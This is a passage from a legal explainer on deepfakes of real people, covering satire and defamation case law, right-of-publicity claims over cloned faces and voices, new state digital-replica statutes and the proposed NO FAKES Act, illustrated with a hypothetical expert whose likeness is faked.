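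The Supreme Court of Texas reversed that decision two years later. It said that the reasonable reader "is no dullard", a phrase it took from a California case. Some actual readers will always misunderstand, so a plaintiff can't win by producing a few of them. The court noted that the Beijing Evening News had once repeated as fact a story from the satirical newspaper The Onion, which said Congress would leave Washington unless it got a Capitol with a retractable roof. The court also refused to count readers who made up their minds after the first few paragraphs. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case. That left the ruling in place, but the Reporters Committee pointed out that it was not an endorsement.

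The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., went a little further in *Farah v. Esquire Magazine* (2013). Joseph Farah had published a book arguing that Barack Obama was not eligible to be president. The day after its release, Esquire's politics blog announced that Farah was recalling and pulping all 200,000 copies, and quoted him as saying that he could not "in good conscience publish it". About 90 minutes later, Esquire added a note explaining that the post was satire. Farah and the book's author, Jerome Corsi, sued for more than $120 million, saying that customers had demanded refunds and shops had taken the book off their shelves. They cited Esquire's note as evidence of how many people had been confused.

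The court dismissed the suit before the evidence-gathering stage. It asked what a reasonable reader would think "after time for reflection" rather than at first glance. It also declined to hold the clarifying note against Esquire, because doing so would discourage publishers from correcting misunderstandings. The related claims, including false light, failed along with the defamation claim.

Anthony Novak created a Facebook page that copied the name and profile picture of the police department in Parma, Ohio, and used it to advertise such things as a "Pedophile Reform event". The page stayed up for about 12 hours, and roughly a dozen people called the police about it. Officers arrested him for using a computer to disrupt police work, and he spent four days in jail. A jury acquitted him, and he sued the city and two officers for violating his rights.

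In the Sixth Circuit's first *Novak v. City of Parma* decision (2019), Judge Amul Thapar wrote that the law does not use a "most gullible person on Facebook" standard. Even if Novak's page had confused a hundred people, that would not settle whether it was a parody. A jury would have to decide that question, though Novak had alleged enough for a jury to find in his favour.

Neither a jury nor the appeals court ever decided whether Novak's page was parody. In its 2022 *Novak* decision, the appeals court ruled for the officers because of qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violate a clearly established right. Novak had deleted comments that told visitors the page was fake, and when the police posted a warning about it, he copied the warning word for word onto his own page. He said both acts deepened the satire. According to the ACLU of Ohio's *Novak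 v. City of Parma, et al. (amicus)*, a lower court had separated the page's content from his conduct in confusing the public, and held that the First Amendment did not protect the conduct. Judge Thapar called whether the acts were protected "a difficult question" and left it open, observing that impersonating the police is not protected speech. Novak lost the case, although lawyers often cite it as a victory for parody.

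### The cues that give a joke away

The Texas and Washington courts looked for signs by which a careful reader would recognize the piece as parody. They weighed the signs together, so no single sign had to be enough.

- **Absurd content.** In the Observer's story, officials put the six-year-old in ankle shackles, partly because of a reprimand for spraying a boy with pineapple juice. A religious group in it went by the acronym GOOF. Esquire credited Corsi with a nonexistent book about a "Great Moon Landing Cover-Up".
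- **The outlet.** The Observer had earlier published mock safety tips for the Dallas light rail, among them "share your ammo". Esquire had run "Sex Tips from Donald Rumsfeld". Both courts assumed that regular readers knew this, and knew about the real controversy behind each piece.
- **Tone and style.** The Observer's photograph of a smiling child carried the caption "Do they make handcuffs this small?" Esquire used a screaming headline, a siren symbol borrowed from the Drudge Report website, and an anonymous source who swore more than sources usually do in print.
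- **Labels.** Neither article had one when it first appeared. The Texas judges said that a disclaimer would have helped readers, but treated it as only one signal among many.

All of these cues were in the text or close to it. Someone who picked up the Observer had the whole newspaper in hand, including its name and other articles. A printed quotation doesn't reproduce the person's voice, so readers can judge it only by the words and the publication.

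### The fake late-night hosts of 2026

A realistic video can lack all four. The clearest examples are deepfakes of American late-night television hosts, who open their programmes with a monologue of jokes about the news. Some clips appeared in September 2025, when the network ABC had suspended Jimmy Kimmel's programme. LateNighter's *AI Clips of Jimmy Kimmel Are Spreading on Social Media* found at least a dozen fakes on TikTok. In one, Kimmel assured viewers that he was not "throwing in the towel", as a suspended host might plausibly say.

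By the summer of 2026 there were many more fake late-night clips. LateNighter, which covers the late-night business, found dozens of invented Kimmel monologues on at least half a dozen YouTube channels, the earliest from late May. Their thumbnails matched those of the real programme, and new videos kept appearing while Kimmel was on his summer break. NPR's *Are you sure that Kimmel clip was real?*, broadcast on 30 August, described one about Donald Trump's golf that had more than 230,000 views after three weeks. A fake Jon Stewart discussing the Italian prime minister had been on TikTok for over two months without a visible AI label. One viewer commented "Thank you Jimmy for speaking the truth" under a fake Kimmel video.

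Hardly anything in a fake Jimmy Kimmel clip is absurd. The real Kimmel mocks Trump most nights, and his programme posts clips online every day. Jed Rosenzweig, LateNighter's editor, told NPR that this gives the fakes "a kind of camouflage". The copied voice and setting reproduce the show's tone. Most viewers have never heard of the channel posting the clip, and they may not look at its name in their feed. Hany Farid, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College who analyses deepfakes, said that he could often make one from a single image, 15 seconds of voice and a script.

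The videos still contain some cues that they are fake. Rosenzweig noticed odd gestures and writing that did not sound like a live monologue. Kimmel also usually disappears after about ten seconds, while the cloned voice continues over news footage. The Observer's writer put cues in the story for readers to find, as part of the joke. The cues in the videos are flaws in the imitation, and a better video model would remove them without any change to the script.

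A sensational style has also become a less reliable sign of parody. The court in *Farah* counted an exclamatory headline as a sign of satire, but many sincere YouTube channels use the same style. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found deepfakes of Jack Smith, the former special counsel who prosecuted Trump, with titles such as "Kash Patel FREEZES As Judge PLAYS FBI Wiretaps". In the videos, a synthetic Smith sat at a desk and read legal commentary for 10 to 15 minutes. They drew more than a million views.

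It isn't clear that the Kimmel clips are parodies. They mock Trump, while Kimmel only delivers the jokes, and their makers did not answer NPR's questions about their motives. Farid suspects they were motivated by either ideology or advertising money. Whether the clips count as parody matters little for a defamation claim, because a court would ask only what a reasonable viewer would believe. A viewer could well believe that Kimmel told these jokes. Kimmel would still have trouble winning, since attributing more jokes about Trump to him does not obviously damage his reputation. Louis Tompros, a lawyer who handles AI cases, told NPR that such fakes fall into "a little bit of a gap in the law". Kimmel may have a better claim over the use of his face and voice, where some courts ask whether the maker has transformed the likeness into something new.

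### Dr A's two satirical videos

Video 2 shows a realistic likeness of Dr A, with a label calling the video satire. Suppose the label stays on screen throughout, in letters large enough to read on a phone. A judge would probably dismiss her defamation claim early, as in *Farah*, because a reasonable viewer considers the whole clip, including the label. If Dr A is a public figure, *Falwell* would also defeat a claim for emotional distress.

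A label that few people will see offers much less protection. Hustler's disclaimer was in small print, but the page was so far-fetched that readers hardly needed it. If Video 2 runs for ten minutes and the word "satire" appears for one second at the end, or only in a description that viewers have to click to open, a judge might send the case to a jury. The wording could matter too, because viewers who read "Made with AI" learn how the clip was made but not whether Dr A agreed to it. Neil deGrasse Tyson has shown an AI version of himself on his own programme, so a viewer might reasonably assume that Dr A had authorised this one.

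If a stranger crops the label off the clip and reposts it, a court would presumably judge the original maker by the version he published and the stranger by the cropped one. The stranger would struggle to justify removing the only sign that the clip was a joke.

Video 3 has no label, so the result depends mostly on what the fake Dr A says. If she announces that the AI system is safe because it remembered her birthday and promised to spare her cat, the maker should win. No court in these cases required a label on a joke that a reasonable person could recognise without one. If she says calmly that newer tests have changed her mind, viewers have no sign that the video is a joke.

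The maker could still cite *Farah*, which also involved an invented change of position, but the case helps less than it first appears to. The judges thought it inconceivable that Farah would disown a book he had promoted in more than 40 articles, and they treated this as the main sign of satire. The maker could argue that viewers who know Dr A's testimony should likewise find her sudden recantation incredible. But Esquire's readers had several other cues, and Farah was a campaigner who had kept to his position when the evidence went against him, whereas a change of mind is normal for a scientist. Many people who see the clip will also never have heard of Dr A. The court read the post as the blog's own politically informed readers would have, which is hard to do for a video that a recommendation algorithm shows to strangers.

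If Dr A is a public figure, she would also have to prove actual malice. Whitten and Isaacks argued that the Observer had actual malice simply because it knew the quotations were invented. The Texas court rejected this argument because satirists always know their material is invented. It held that the plaintiff in a satire case must show that the publisher knew, or recklessly disregarded, that people could reasonably take the piece as stating actual facts.

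The maker's behaviour would then be important evidence. The Observer's staff said they had discussed how to make the joke clear to readers, and had chosen a six-year-old because Texas cannot detain a child that young. When some readers were fooled, the editor answered their queries and added a satire heading to the online version. The court treated these corrections as evidence against actual malice. If the maker of Video 3 reads comments from people who believe it and deletes comments that explain the joke, as Novak did, Dr A's lawyers could argue that he wanted viewers to stay fooled. She would still have to prove damage to her reputation.

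### Whether a realistic fake should need a label

One response to videos like these is to expect a label on any realistic fake. Readers can usually recognize written satire because the writer has to exaggerate to be funny. A fake video can be realistic in every respect, and then a label may be the only sign that the event never happened. Adding one also takes almost no effort. Even the Texas judges, who ruled for the Observer, accepted that a disclaimer would have helped.

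Satirists object that a label ruins the joke. In the 2019 *Novak* opinion, the court said that a parody "need not spoil its own punchline", relying on *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), a copyright case in which the Supreme Court saw no reason to make parodists state the obvious. In Thapar's account, good parody is close enough to reality to cause a moment of doubt before the reader gets the joke. The Onion made a similar argument in a brief supporting Novak's petition to the Supreme Court, which declined to hear the case in 2023. Satirists have long fooled some of their audience. The court in *Farah* recalled that the English church establishment at first welcomed Daniel Defoe's pamphlet *The Shortest Way with the Dissenters*, which mocked it. A law requiring labels would also raise a compelled-speech problem.

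Neil deGrasse Tyson's flat-earth clip suggests a middle course between labeling a fake at the start and never labeling it. He let viewers wonder whether the clip was real, then revealed the fake himself. A court that looks at the whole work should accept this late disclosure, but the disclosure is lost when someone reposts only the first half.

Existing case law supports the satirists on both points: no decision discussed here makes a label a condition of protection, and all three courts refused to judge what a reasonable reader would believe by the readers who were fooled. But the two courts that found the satire protected, in Texas and Washington, did so only after listing other cues that it was satire. The Texas judges explained that this kind of satire works because the reader realises from "the very outrageousness of the words" that it is a put-on. That reasoning does little to help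 a maker who has given Dr A a perfect face, a perfect voice and a sensible script. He has no duty to label Video 3, but without a label he may be unable to point the jury to anything a reasonable viewer would have noticed.

None of these courts had to judge a copied face and voice, and it appears unsettled how they would. They should probably ask whether a reasonable viewer would believe the particular video. Most recordings of hearings are still genuine, so a viewer can reasonably believe one that looks and sounds right. A defendant might argue that a reasonable viewer now distrusts every clip of a well-known person. If judges accepted this, defamation suits over deepfakes would get harder to win as the fakes improved and people grew more suspicious.

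## The right of publicity: who owns a face and a voice

Jimmy Kimmel might object to the fake monologues simply because somebody used his face and voice without asking. The right of publicity is a person's right to control such uses, usually commercial ones. A plaintiff doesn't have to show that the fake harmed their reputation or, in most states, that anyone believed it, so a label reading "made with AI" is a weaker defence than it would be in a defamation case.

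The right of publicity comes from state law, and most states recognise it in some form. In *Roberson v. Rochester Folding Box* (1902), New York's highest court ruled against a teenager whose portrait a flour company had printed on its advertisements without her consent. The legislature responded with a statute in 1903, as Rosenthal and Werbin recount in a history of the law.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

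Section 51 of the New York Civil Rights Law now protects a person's "name, portrait, picture, likeness or voice". In *Lehrman v. Lovo*, a case about cloned voices, Judge J. Paul Oetken (2025) wrote that a plaintiff must show that the defendant used one of these in New York, for advertising or trade, and without written consent. A jury can add punitive damages if the defendant acted knowingly. Section 50 also makes the conduct a misdemeanour.

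Section 3344 of the California Civil Code applies to anyone who "knowingly uses another's name, voice, signature, photograph, or likeness" on products, or to advertise or sell something, without prior consent. California judges also recognise an older claim that doesn't depend on the statute. In *Ross v. Roberts* (2013), which the legal-research company Alexi excerpts, an appeals court said that claim covers uses that benefit the defendant "commercially or otherwise". New York doesn't recognise a non-statutory claim, so a plaintiff there must sue under New York's own statute.

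### Commercial use and the exemption for news

Both statutes mainly restrict sellers. This is the first difficulty for an expert in a public debate, because someone who posts a fake of a scientist to influence a vote isn't selling anything.

The second is that news and commentary are exempt, even though newspapers and broadcasters make money from them. California exempts uses in news, public affairs and political campaigns, and under its statute paid advertising around a piece does not by itself make consent necessary. New York's courts read "purposes of trade" to exclude matters of public interest. In *Delan v. CBS* (1983), which concerned a patient at a state mental hospital, Judge Bracken explained that this exclusion covers informative programmes as well as current news, even when they carry commercials.

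The news exemption does not always cover invented material. In *Spahn v. Julian Messner* (1967), New York's highest court ruled for the baseball pitcher Warren Spahn against the publisher of a children's biography full of imaginary dialogue. The book was flattering, so Spahn could hardly have won a defamation case, but he got an injunction and $10,000. After the National Enquirer promoted a story about a love triangle involving the actor Clint Eastwood, a California court held in *Eastwood v. Superior Court* (1983) that the exemption does not protect a publisher who knows a story is false or recklessly disregards whether it is true.

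These decisions would help Dr A answer a defendant who calls his fabrication "public affairs", but they would not remove her first difficulty, because in each case the publisher was selling the book or newspaper that contained the false material.

### Experts and officials who sell no endorsements

Some states protect only people whose identity already has commercial value. Ohio and Pennsylvania write that condition into their statutes, and a little-known researcher might not meet it. California and New York don't require this of living people. In *Fraley v. Facebook* (2011), a federal judge let Facebook users sue under California law after the company used their names and pictures in advertisements shown to their friends. The users weren't famous, but their recommendations to friends were worth money to advertisers.

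That reasoning suits experts well. David Taylor-Robinson's face was evidently useful for selling a probiotic, whether or not he had ever sold an endorsement.

Under section 3344, a plaintiff can recover actual losses or $750, whichever is greater, plus any profits the defendant made from the use. To establish those profits, the plaintiff has to prove only the gross revenue from the use, and the defendant must then prove any expenses to be deducted. The court may also award punitive damages. The losing side pays the winner's legal fees, so suing carries a financial risk for the plaintiff.

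The $750 minimum exists largely for people who can't prove a commercial loss, and it doesn't grow with the number of copies. In *Miller v. Collectors Universe* (2008), a company put an autograph expert's name on about 14,000 certificates without his permission. A California appeals court allowed him a single award of $750.

A plaintiff who refuses on principle to advertise may recover more. The singer Tom Waits had said publicly that musicians should not do commercials. Frito-Lay then hired a man to imitate his voice in a corn-chip advertisement. In *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992), a federal appeals court upheld $375,000 in compensation, including $200,000 for his distress, and $2 million in punitive damages. Part of the harm was that listeners would think he was a hypocrite. A doctor whose patients expect independent advice could make the same argument, though a jury may be less certain that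 the public knows her views on advertising.

Federal ethics rules generally forbid serving officials to use their office to endorse products, so an agency head whose likeness is used in an advertisement has no lawful fee to lose. She could still seek the seller's profits, because that remedy doesn't depend on what she would have charged. Her claim is much weaker when the advertisement comments on her work. In 1997 New York City's transit authority took down bus advertisements for New York magazine after Mayor Rudolph Giuliani's office complained that they used his name without consent. The advertisements called the magazine possibly the only good thing in the city that Giuliani had not taken credit for. The magazine sued, and in *New York Magazine v. MTA* (1998) a federal appeals court sided with it on First Amendment grounds.

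### Imitated voices: Midler v. Ford

Waits relied on a case that the singer Bette Midler had brought a few years earlier. Ford's advertising agency wanted Midler for a car commercial, but her manager turned it down. The agency then hired Ula Hedwig, one of Midler's backing singers for ten years, and told her to sound as much as possible like Midler's recording of "Do You Want to Dance". The agency had a licence from the song's copyright owner, and the commercial used neither Midler's name nor her picture, but people who knew Midler's work thought the voice was hers.

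In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), a federal appeals court held that California's section 3344 didn't apply, because the statute covered only the use of a person's own voice and the ad used Hedwig's imitation. But the court let Midler sue under California common law. It reasoned that a voice is "one of the most palpable ways identity is manifested", and that a company which deliberately imitates a singer's distinctive, widely known voice to sell a product takes something that isn't its own. A jury later awarded Midler $400,000 against Ford's advertising agency.

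The judges declined to say that every imitation of a voice in an advertisement is unlawful. The law firm Farella Braun + Martel notes that Midler's and Waits's voices were an important part of their fame, but few strangers would recognise Dr A's voice on its own. This matters little for a video, which also shows her face, but it would matter if an advertisement used her voice as narration without naming her.

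*Midler* also leaves it unclear how California law classifies cloned voices. Software builds the clone from recordings of the person, but she never spoke the words. A California judge could treat the clone as her "voice" under section 3344 or, following *Midler*, as an imitation.

### Cloned voices: Lehrman v. Lovo

Oetken faced a version of this question under New York law. In 2019 and 2020, anonymous buyers contacted the voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage on Fiverr, a website for freelance work. One buyer paid Sage $400 for what he called test scripts for radio advertisements. Another paid Lehrman $1,200 and promised to use his recordings only for academic research. The actors allege that both buyers worked for Lovo, a company that sells computer-generated voices, and that Lovo cloned their voices and offered the clones to subscribers as "Sally Coleman" and "Kyle Snow". They found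 out when they heard what seemed to be Lehrman's voice narrating a podcast.

In July 2025 Oetken assumed the actors' account was true and allowed their claim under section 51 to proceed. Lovo had argued that because New York passed a separate law on digital replicas of dead people, the older statute must exclude replicas of the living. Oetken replied that New York's highest court had accepted, in a 2018 case about a video-game character, that a computer-generated image can be a "portrait". He saw no reason to read "voice" more narrowly. The invented names did not defeat the claim either, because the actors said Lovo had copied their voices whole.

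Lovo also argued that the actors had missed the one-year deadline for suing. In New York, the year normally starts when the defendant first publishes the material. But a new publication restarts the year, and Oetken thought this rule could apply to software that keeps producing new clips in the same voice.

The actors could also sue for breach of contract and under New York's consumer-protection laws, because Lovo had promised subscribers full commercial rights that it may not have had. Sage kept a copyright claim over Lovo's use of her original recording.

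Most of the other claims failed. Copyright protects a particular recording, and federal law expressly allows others to imitate its sounds, so a clone that speaks new words doesn't infringe. The trademark claim failed because the actors sold their voices as a service and had not shown that the voices worked mainly as a brand. Oetken worried that a broader rule would let an actor sue a newcomer who merely sounded similar. The fraud claim failed because the actors had not identified the kind of financial loss that New York law compensates, and section 51 displaced their claims for unjust enrichment and conversion. Oetken dismissed a copyright claim over the training of Lovo's software but let the actors amend it.

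They did so on 31 July 2025, and Lovo again asked the judge to dismiss the training claim, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI lawsuits. Lovo then filed for bankruptcy. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Oetken halted the case in late May 2026, shortly before a hearing, and that Lovo valued its assets at $245,224. The actors may recover little even if they are right.

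The decision gives living people in New York a good argument against commercial voice clones. But it binds no other court, and it gives little guidance on satire or political speech because Lovo never raised a First Amendment defence.

A California case may go further. In October 2026 a judge refused to dismiss former NPR host David Greene's suit over an AI voice in Google's NotebookLM (Coats, 2026, *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*). Greene still has to prove his claims.

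### When a copy becomes something new

A defendant who sells a person's likeness may have a First Amendment defence if he has transformed it. The California Supreme Court set out this test in *Comedy III Productions v. Gary Saderup* (2001). Saderup, an artist, made a charcoal drawing of the late comedy trio the Three Stooges and sold it on prints and T-shirts. The company that owned the comedians' publicity rights sued him.

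The court borrowed a test from copyright law, under which judges ask whether the artist has added enough creative expression to make the work more than "a mere celebrity likeness or imitation". They consider whether the likeness is one of the raw materials of a new work or the "very sum and substance" of what the defendant sells. In close cases, they can also ask whether buyers are paying mainly for the celebrity's fame. The court said Andy Warhol's celebrity portraits might pass this test, but ruled against Saderup because his drawings, though skilful, were literal.

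Two appeals courts applied the test to video games in 2013. Electronic Arts sold college football games whose players had no names but matched real athletes in details such as height, weight, jersey number and home state. Ryan Hart, a former Rutgers quarterback, sued under New Jersey law, and Sam Keller, who had played for Arizona State and Nebraska, sued under California law. Electronic Arts argued that its games contained much original work and that users could alter the players.

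Both courts rejected this defence, each by two votes to one, in *Hart v. Electronic Arts* and *Keller v. Electronic Arts*. The majorities focused on the company's depiction of the athletes, which showed them playing football, the activity they were known for. The dissenting judges would have considered the creativity of the whole game. Electronic Arts and its licensing partner later settled with the athletes for $40 million.

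An exact deepfake tends to fail this test for the same reason. The more accurate the copy, the less its maker has added to the likeness. Having the person say something new may not be enough to pass. In *No Doubt v. Activision* (2011), users of a music game could make exact copies of the band No Doubt perform songs that the band would never have chosen. A California appeals court still treated them as literal copies of rock musicians performing rock music. A deepfake of Kimmel delivering a monologue from his own set, on a channel that earns advertising money, looks similar. The clip that put Jensen Huang into *The Matrix* has a better chance because it shows him doing something he is not known for.

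A political message does not necessarily change the result, because judges look mainly at how the defendant has altered the likeness. That focus is in tension with the rest of First Amendment law, which gives political speech its strongest protection. The *Comedy III* court partly anticipated this problem. It said that the right protects economic value and does not let celebrities censor portrayals they dislike, and that satire or subtle social criticism can count as transformation. The maker of a political fake could therefore argue that his script is the creative contribution.

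Some judges avoid the test. Jeffrey Sarver, an army bomb-disposal sergeant, sued over *The Hurt Locker*, believing its main character was based on him. In *Sarver v. Chartier* (2016), a federal appeals court applied strict scrutiny and held that the First Amendment barred his claim. The film dealt with the Iraq war, a matter of public concern, and Sarver had never built a career on his public image. By that reasoning, a scientist has a weaker claim than an entertainer over the use of her likeness in a political work. She could reply that the film used an actor, whereas a deepfake passes for a recording of her.

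### New state laws on digital replicas

Since 2024, states have been adding digital replicas to their publicity laws. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) calls the result a growing and at times inconsistent patchwork. Congress is considering the NO FAKES Act, which would create a national right.

Most of the new laws protect ordinary people as well as celebrities. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, covers any individual's voice, including simulations of it. Washington's *Substitute Senate Bill 5886* (2026) covers every individual, whether or not that person ever made money from the right of publicity. New York is an exception, because its replica statute, section 50-f of the Civil Rights Law, covers dead people whose identity had commercial value, while the living still rely on section 51.

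The states differ more over commercial use. Washington's law defines a "forged digital likeness" as a recording that is indistinguishable from a genuine one, misrepresents the person's appearance, speech or conduct, and is likely to deceive a reasonable person. The law carries a $3,000 civil penalty and lets victims claim for non-financial harm. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit emphasises that it applies in non-commercial settings, but it only covers uses on goods, in advertising or in fund-raising. It therefore covers a charity that uses a fake to raise money, but not a hoaxer who only wants to change votes.

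Tennessee's ELVIS Act goes further, because a person who makes someone's voice or likeness available to the public, knowing that the use is unauthorised, can be liable without advertising anything. The law firm Latham & Watkins concludes in *The ELVIS Act* that this could effectively eliminate the commercial-use requirement in many cases. The act also allows suits against some distributors of cloning tools, which another firm, Proskauer, describes as novel. Since 2025, Illinois's Right of Publicity Act has similarly forbidden people to distribute recordings that they know contain an unauthorised digital replica.

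Utah's legislators had cases like Dr A's more directly in mind. Senator Kirk Cullimore, who sponsored the Utah Legislature's *S.B. 256*, wanted to fill the gap between commercial claims and defamation, according to Citizen Portal's summary of the debate. Since May 2026, the Utah Code has given each individual the exclusive right to consent to an artificial recreation of their identity.

All four states exempt some speech. Utah's exemptions include news, parody, satire and commentary, but only if the work doesn't falsely suggest that the person took part, as the Better Utah Institute explains. A realistic satire without a label might fail that condition even if its script is absurd. Tennessee also exempts news, criticism and parody, but only to the extent that the First Amendment protects the use, which a satirist can't be sure of in advance. *Striking the Right Balance*, a Vermont Law Review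 article, warns that the ELVIS Act could discourage many kinds of expressive work.

Washington's legislature may have accidentally left forged digital likenesses out of an exemption in the state's publicity law. The law already exempted political, newsworthy and satirical uses of a person's "name, voice, signature, photograph, or likeness". The legislature added forged digital likenesses to the list of things people may not use, but did not amend the exemption to match. A judge would probably apply the exemption to them anyway, since a literal reading would raise serious First Amendment doubts.

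### Dr A's false endorsement and false recantation

Dr A has a strong claim in California over Video 4, which shows her endorsing a product, because the maker knowingly used her face and voice to advertise without her consent. He is not reporting news, and an exact copy of her with a sales script adds little to her likeness. If a judge orders him to remove the video, section 3344 gives him two business days unless the order sets another deadline.

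She may still have trouble recovering money from anyone. If the seller made or commissioned the video, she can claim the profits from it. If an unknown affiliate made it, the seller will deny involvement, as Wellness Nest did when Full Fact contacted it. She would then have to show that the seller authorised the video or is legally responsible for the affiliate. California also exempts the owners of advertising media unless they knew the use was unauthorised, and courts disagree about whether Section 230 shields platforms from publicity claims. She could add a claim for false endorsement under federal trademark law.

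Video 1 is a much harder case for her. The maker sent a false recantation to legislators and sold nothing, so her claim fails at the first step under section 51 and almost certainly under section 3344. He can't show that he transformed her likeness, but he needs that defence only if she has a claim. Her best chance is California's non-statutory claim. She could argue that defeating a bill is an advantage "otherwise" than commercial, and cite *Eastwood* because the maker knew that the recantation was false. No decision discussed here extends the claim that far, and *Sarver* weighs against doing so.

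Her position would improve if the company that makes the AI system paid to circulate Video 1 to customers. The recantation would then advertise a product she had called unsafe, and the case would resemble Video 4.

In Utah, she might not need to show a commercial use. The maker invented her participation, which appears to rule out the exemption for commentary. The Tennessee and Illinois laws concern recordings made available to the public, so they might also help her if he posted the video publicly, but a private email to a dozen legislators may not count. Any of these claims would be open to a First Amendment challenge. The state could more easily defend applying its law to a fake meant to deceive a legislature than to an obvious joke, but the right to consent covers both unless an exemption applies.

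## The NO FAKES Act: a proposed federal right over digital replicas

Under publicity law, Dr A's chances against a fake that sells nothing depend on which state she lives or sues in. The NO FAKES Act, still only a bill in Congress, would add to state laws by giving people a federal right to decide who may publish a realistic computer-generated copy of their face or voice, whether or not anyone makes money from it. The Senate Judiciary Committee amended the bill and reported it to the full Senate on 24 June 2026 as the *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (S. 4591; U.S. Senate, 2026).

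### Four versions and an objection in the Senate

The law firm Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026) counts four versions in about three years: a discussion draft in 2023, then bills in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Senators Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, lead the current effort. The Senate bill has eight sponsors from each party, and the House has a matching bill.

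The Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026, by a voice vote according to Donaldson (2026) of the law firm Holland & Knight. A news report carried by ArcaMax lists four senators who nonetheless voiced concerns, mostly about free speech: the Democrat Alex Padilla and the Republicans Ted Cruz, Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt.

On 30 September Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which skips a formal vote but fails if any senator objects. Cruz objected, although he had voted for the bill in committee, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). The Senate could still hold an ordinary vote, but this Congress ends in early January 2027, when its unfinished bills expire.

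### What counts as a digital replica

The bill defines a digital replica as a newly created, computer-generated and "highly realistic" representation that people can readily identify as a particular person's voice or appearance. It must be part of a recording, image, video or transmission in which the person did not perform or appear. Altered footage of a real appearance also counts if the changes are material and affect its "fundamental character".

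The doctored footage of David Taylor-Robinson would qualify, since it turned a children's doctor's real talks into a sales pitch about menopause. A smaller edit is harder to classify. Changing "unsafe" to "safe" in the recording of Dr A's testimony would replace only one word but reverse her meaning. A judge would probably call that a change of fundamental character, though the bill does not define the phrase.

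An obvious cartoon of Dr A isn't a replica because it isn't highly realistic. The bill also doesn't cover invented quotations in print or human mimics, such as the singer who imitated Bette Midler for Ford.

### Who holds the right, and for how long

Every individual, "living or dead", would have the right, with no requirement of fame or commercial value. It would be a property right, though a living person could only license it and couldn't sell it outright.

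A licence for a living adult can last at most ten years. The person must sign it, and it must include a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. For a child, the limit is five years, a court must approve the licence, and it ends when the child turns 18. Union agreements that cover digital replicas can set different terms. A company may keep using a replica after the licence expires if it made the replica under the licence and keeps to the terms. An expert who lets a university build a teaching avatar of her should read those terms carefully, because the university may be able to keep using the avatar after the licence expires.

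The right passes to a person's heirs and lasts ten years after death. The heirs can renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after death, if they show authorised public use of the voice or likeness in the last two years of each period. The committee made renewal easier by letting a recording on sale count as use if the person is identifiable in it. The heirs of a scientist whose recorded lectures still sell could probably keep renewing the right until that limit.

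### Publishing a replica, or selling a tool to make one

A person becomes liable by making a replica available to the public without the right holder's permission, even if the replica fooled no one, damaged no reputation and advertised nothing. Merely creating a replica is not a violation.

However, the person is liable only if they know that the material is an unauthorised replica or deliberately avoid finding out. A legislator's aide who posts Video 1, believing that Dr A recanted, is not liable. If he then learns that it is fake, he stays protected by taking it down as soon as he feasibly can. Platforms are generally liable for users' posts only after receiving a formal complaint or a court order.

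The bill also covers a narrow range of tools. A company would be liable if it offered a product designed mainly to make unauthorised replicas of specifically identified people, marketed a product for that purpose, or offered one with little other commercial use. This would prohibit an app built to make unauthorised replicas of Dr A, but not a general video generator that can copy anyone, including Dr A.

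The bill exempts internet providers and many non-profit libraries. It also exempts accredited non-profit educational institutions, but only for non-commercial activities. The committee added an exemption for a replica that resembles a real person by pure coincidence, if that person is not publicly recognised or their likeness has no commercial value.

### The exclusions for news, documentary and satire

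The bill would let news organisations use a replica in a "bona fide" (genuine) report on news, public affairs or sport if the replica is the subject of the report or materially relevant to it. A broadcaster could therefore show a fake Jimmy Kimmel monologue in a story about such fakes. The channels on which a synthetic Jack Smith read out legal commentary would have more difficulty using this exception, because even if a judge accepted the commentary as news, the fake Smith only presented it.

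The bill excludes documentary, historical and biographical works that portray a real person as themselves, even with some fictionalisation. The exclusion does not apply if the replica creates the false impression that the work is an authentic recording in which the person took part. Adam Bhala Lough's documentary about Sam Altman should qualify because he was open about having built a fake Altman. It would not qualify if he had presented the same conversations as real interviews. A separate limit covers replicas in music that accompanies films, and it is the only part of the exclusions that mentions the First Amendment.

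One exclusion covers bona fide commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody, if the use is "consistent with the public interest". The false-impression limit does not apply to this exclusion, so a satirist may fool some viewers and still qualify. Utah's satire exemption is stricter on this point. However, the Senate bill does not define "bona fide" or "the public interest", so a judge could decide that a fake without any visible joke isn't bona fide satire.

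The bill also excludes fleeting or negligible uses, and advertisements for an exempt work if the replica is relevant to that work. None of these exclusions covers sexually explicit replicas.

A defendant can't escape liability by labelling a replica as AI-generated or unauthorised. The bill is meant to protect people's right to consent to replicas of themselves, rather than to keep viewers from being misled. A label may still help indirectly, by preventing the false impression that would disqualify a documentary from exemption or by helping to show that a video is genuine satire.

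### From complaint to restoration

Suppose the maker of Video 1 posts it on YouTube a week before the legislature votes. Dr A sends a signed notice to the agent YouTube has registered with the Copyright Office. She identifies herself and the video, says where to find it, and gives her contact details. She must also state that she believes in good faith that the use is unauthorised and that none of the exclusions for news, satire and similar uses applies.

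YouTube must then remove the video "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible" to keep its legal protection. The bill sets no fixed deadline, whereas the Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images. YouTube must also tell both sides about the removal.

Sites built around user uploads would also have to remove later copies that match the video's "digital fingerprint", a code unique to a particular file or piece of material. This would spare Dr A from reporting every identical copy, but an altered copy might not match. When the doctor Maurice Sholas complained about being impersonated, the impersonators added wrinkles to his face. Under the Act, he would probably have had to send a new notice for the altered version.

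The person who posted the video can answer with a counter-notice. The counter-notice must include a physical signature witnessed by a notary, an address and telephone number, and a statement under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake. They must also briefly explain why the video is lawful and agree that a federal court may hear the case. Someone who posted satire anonymously therefore has to give up their anonymity to defend it this way.

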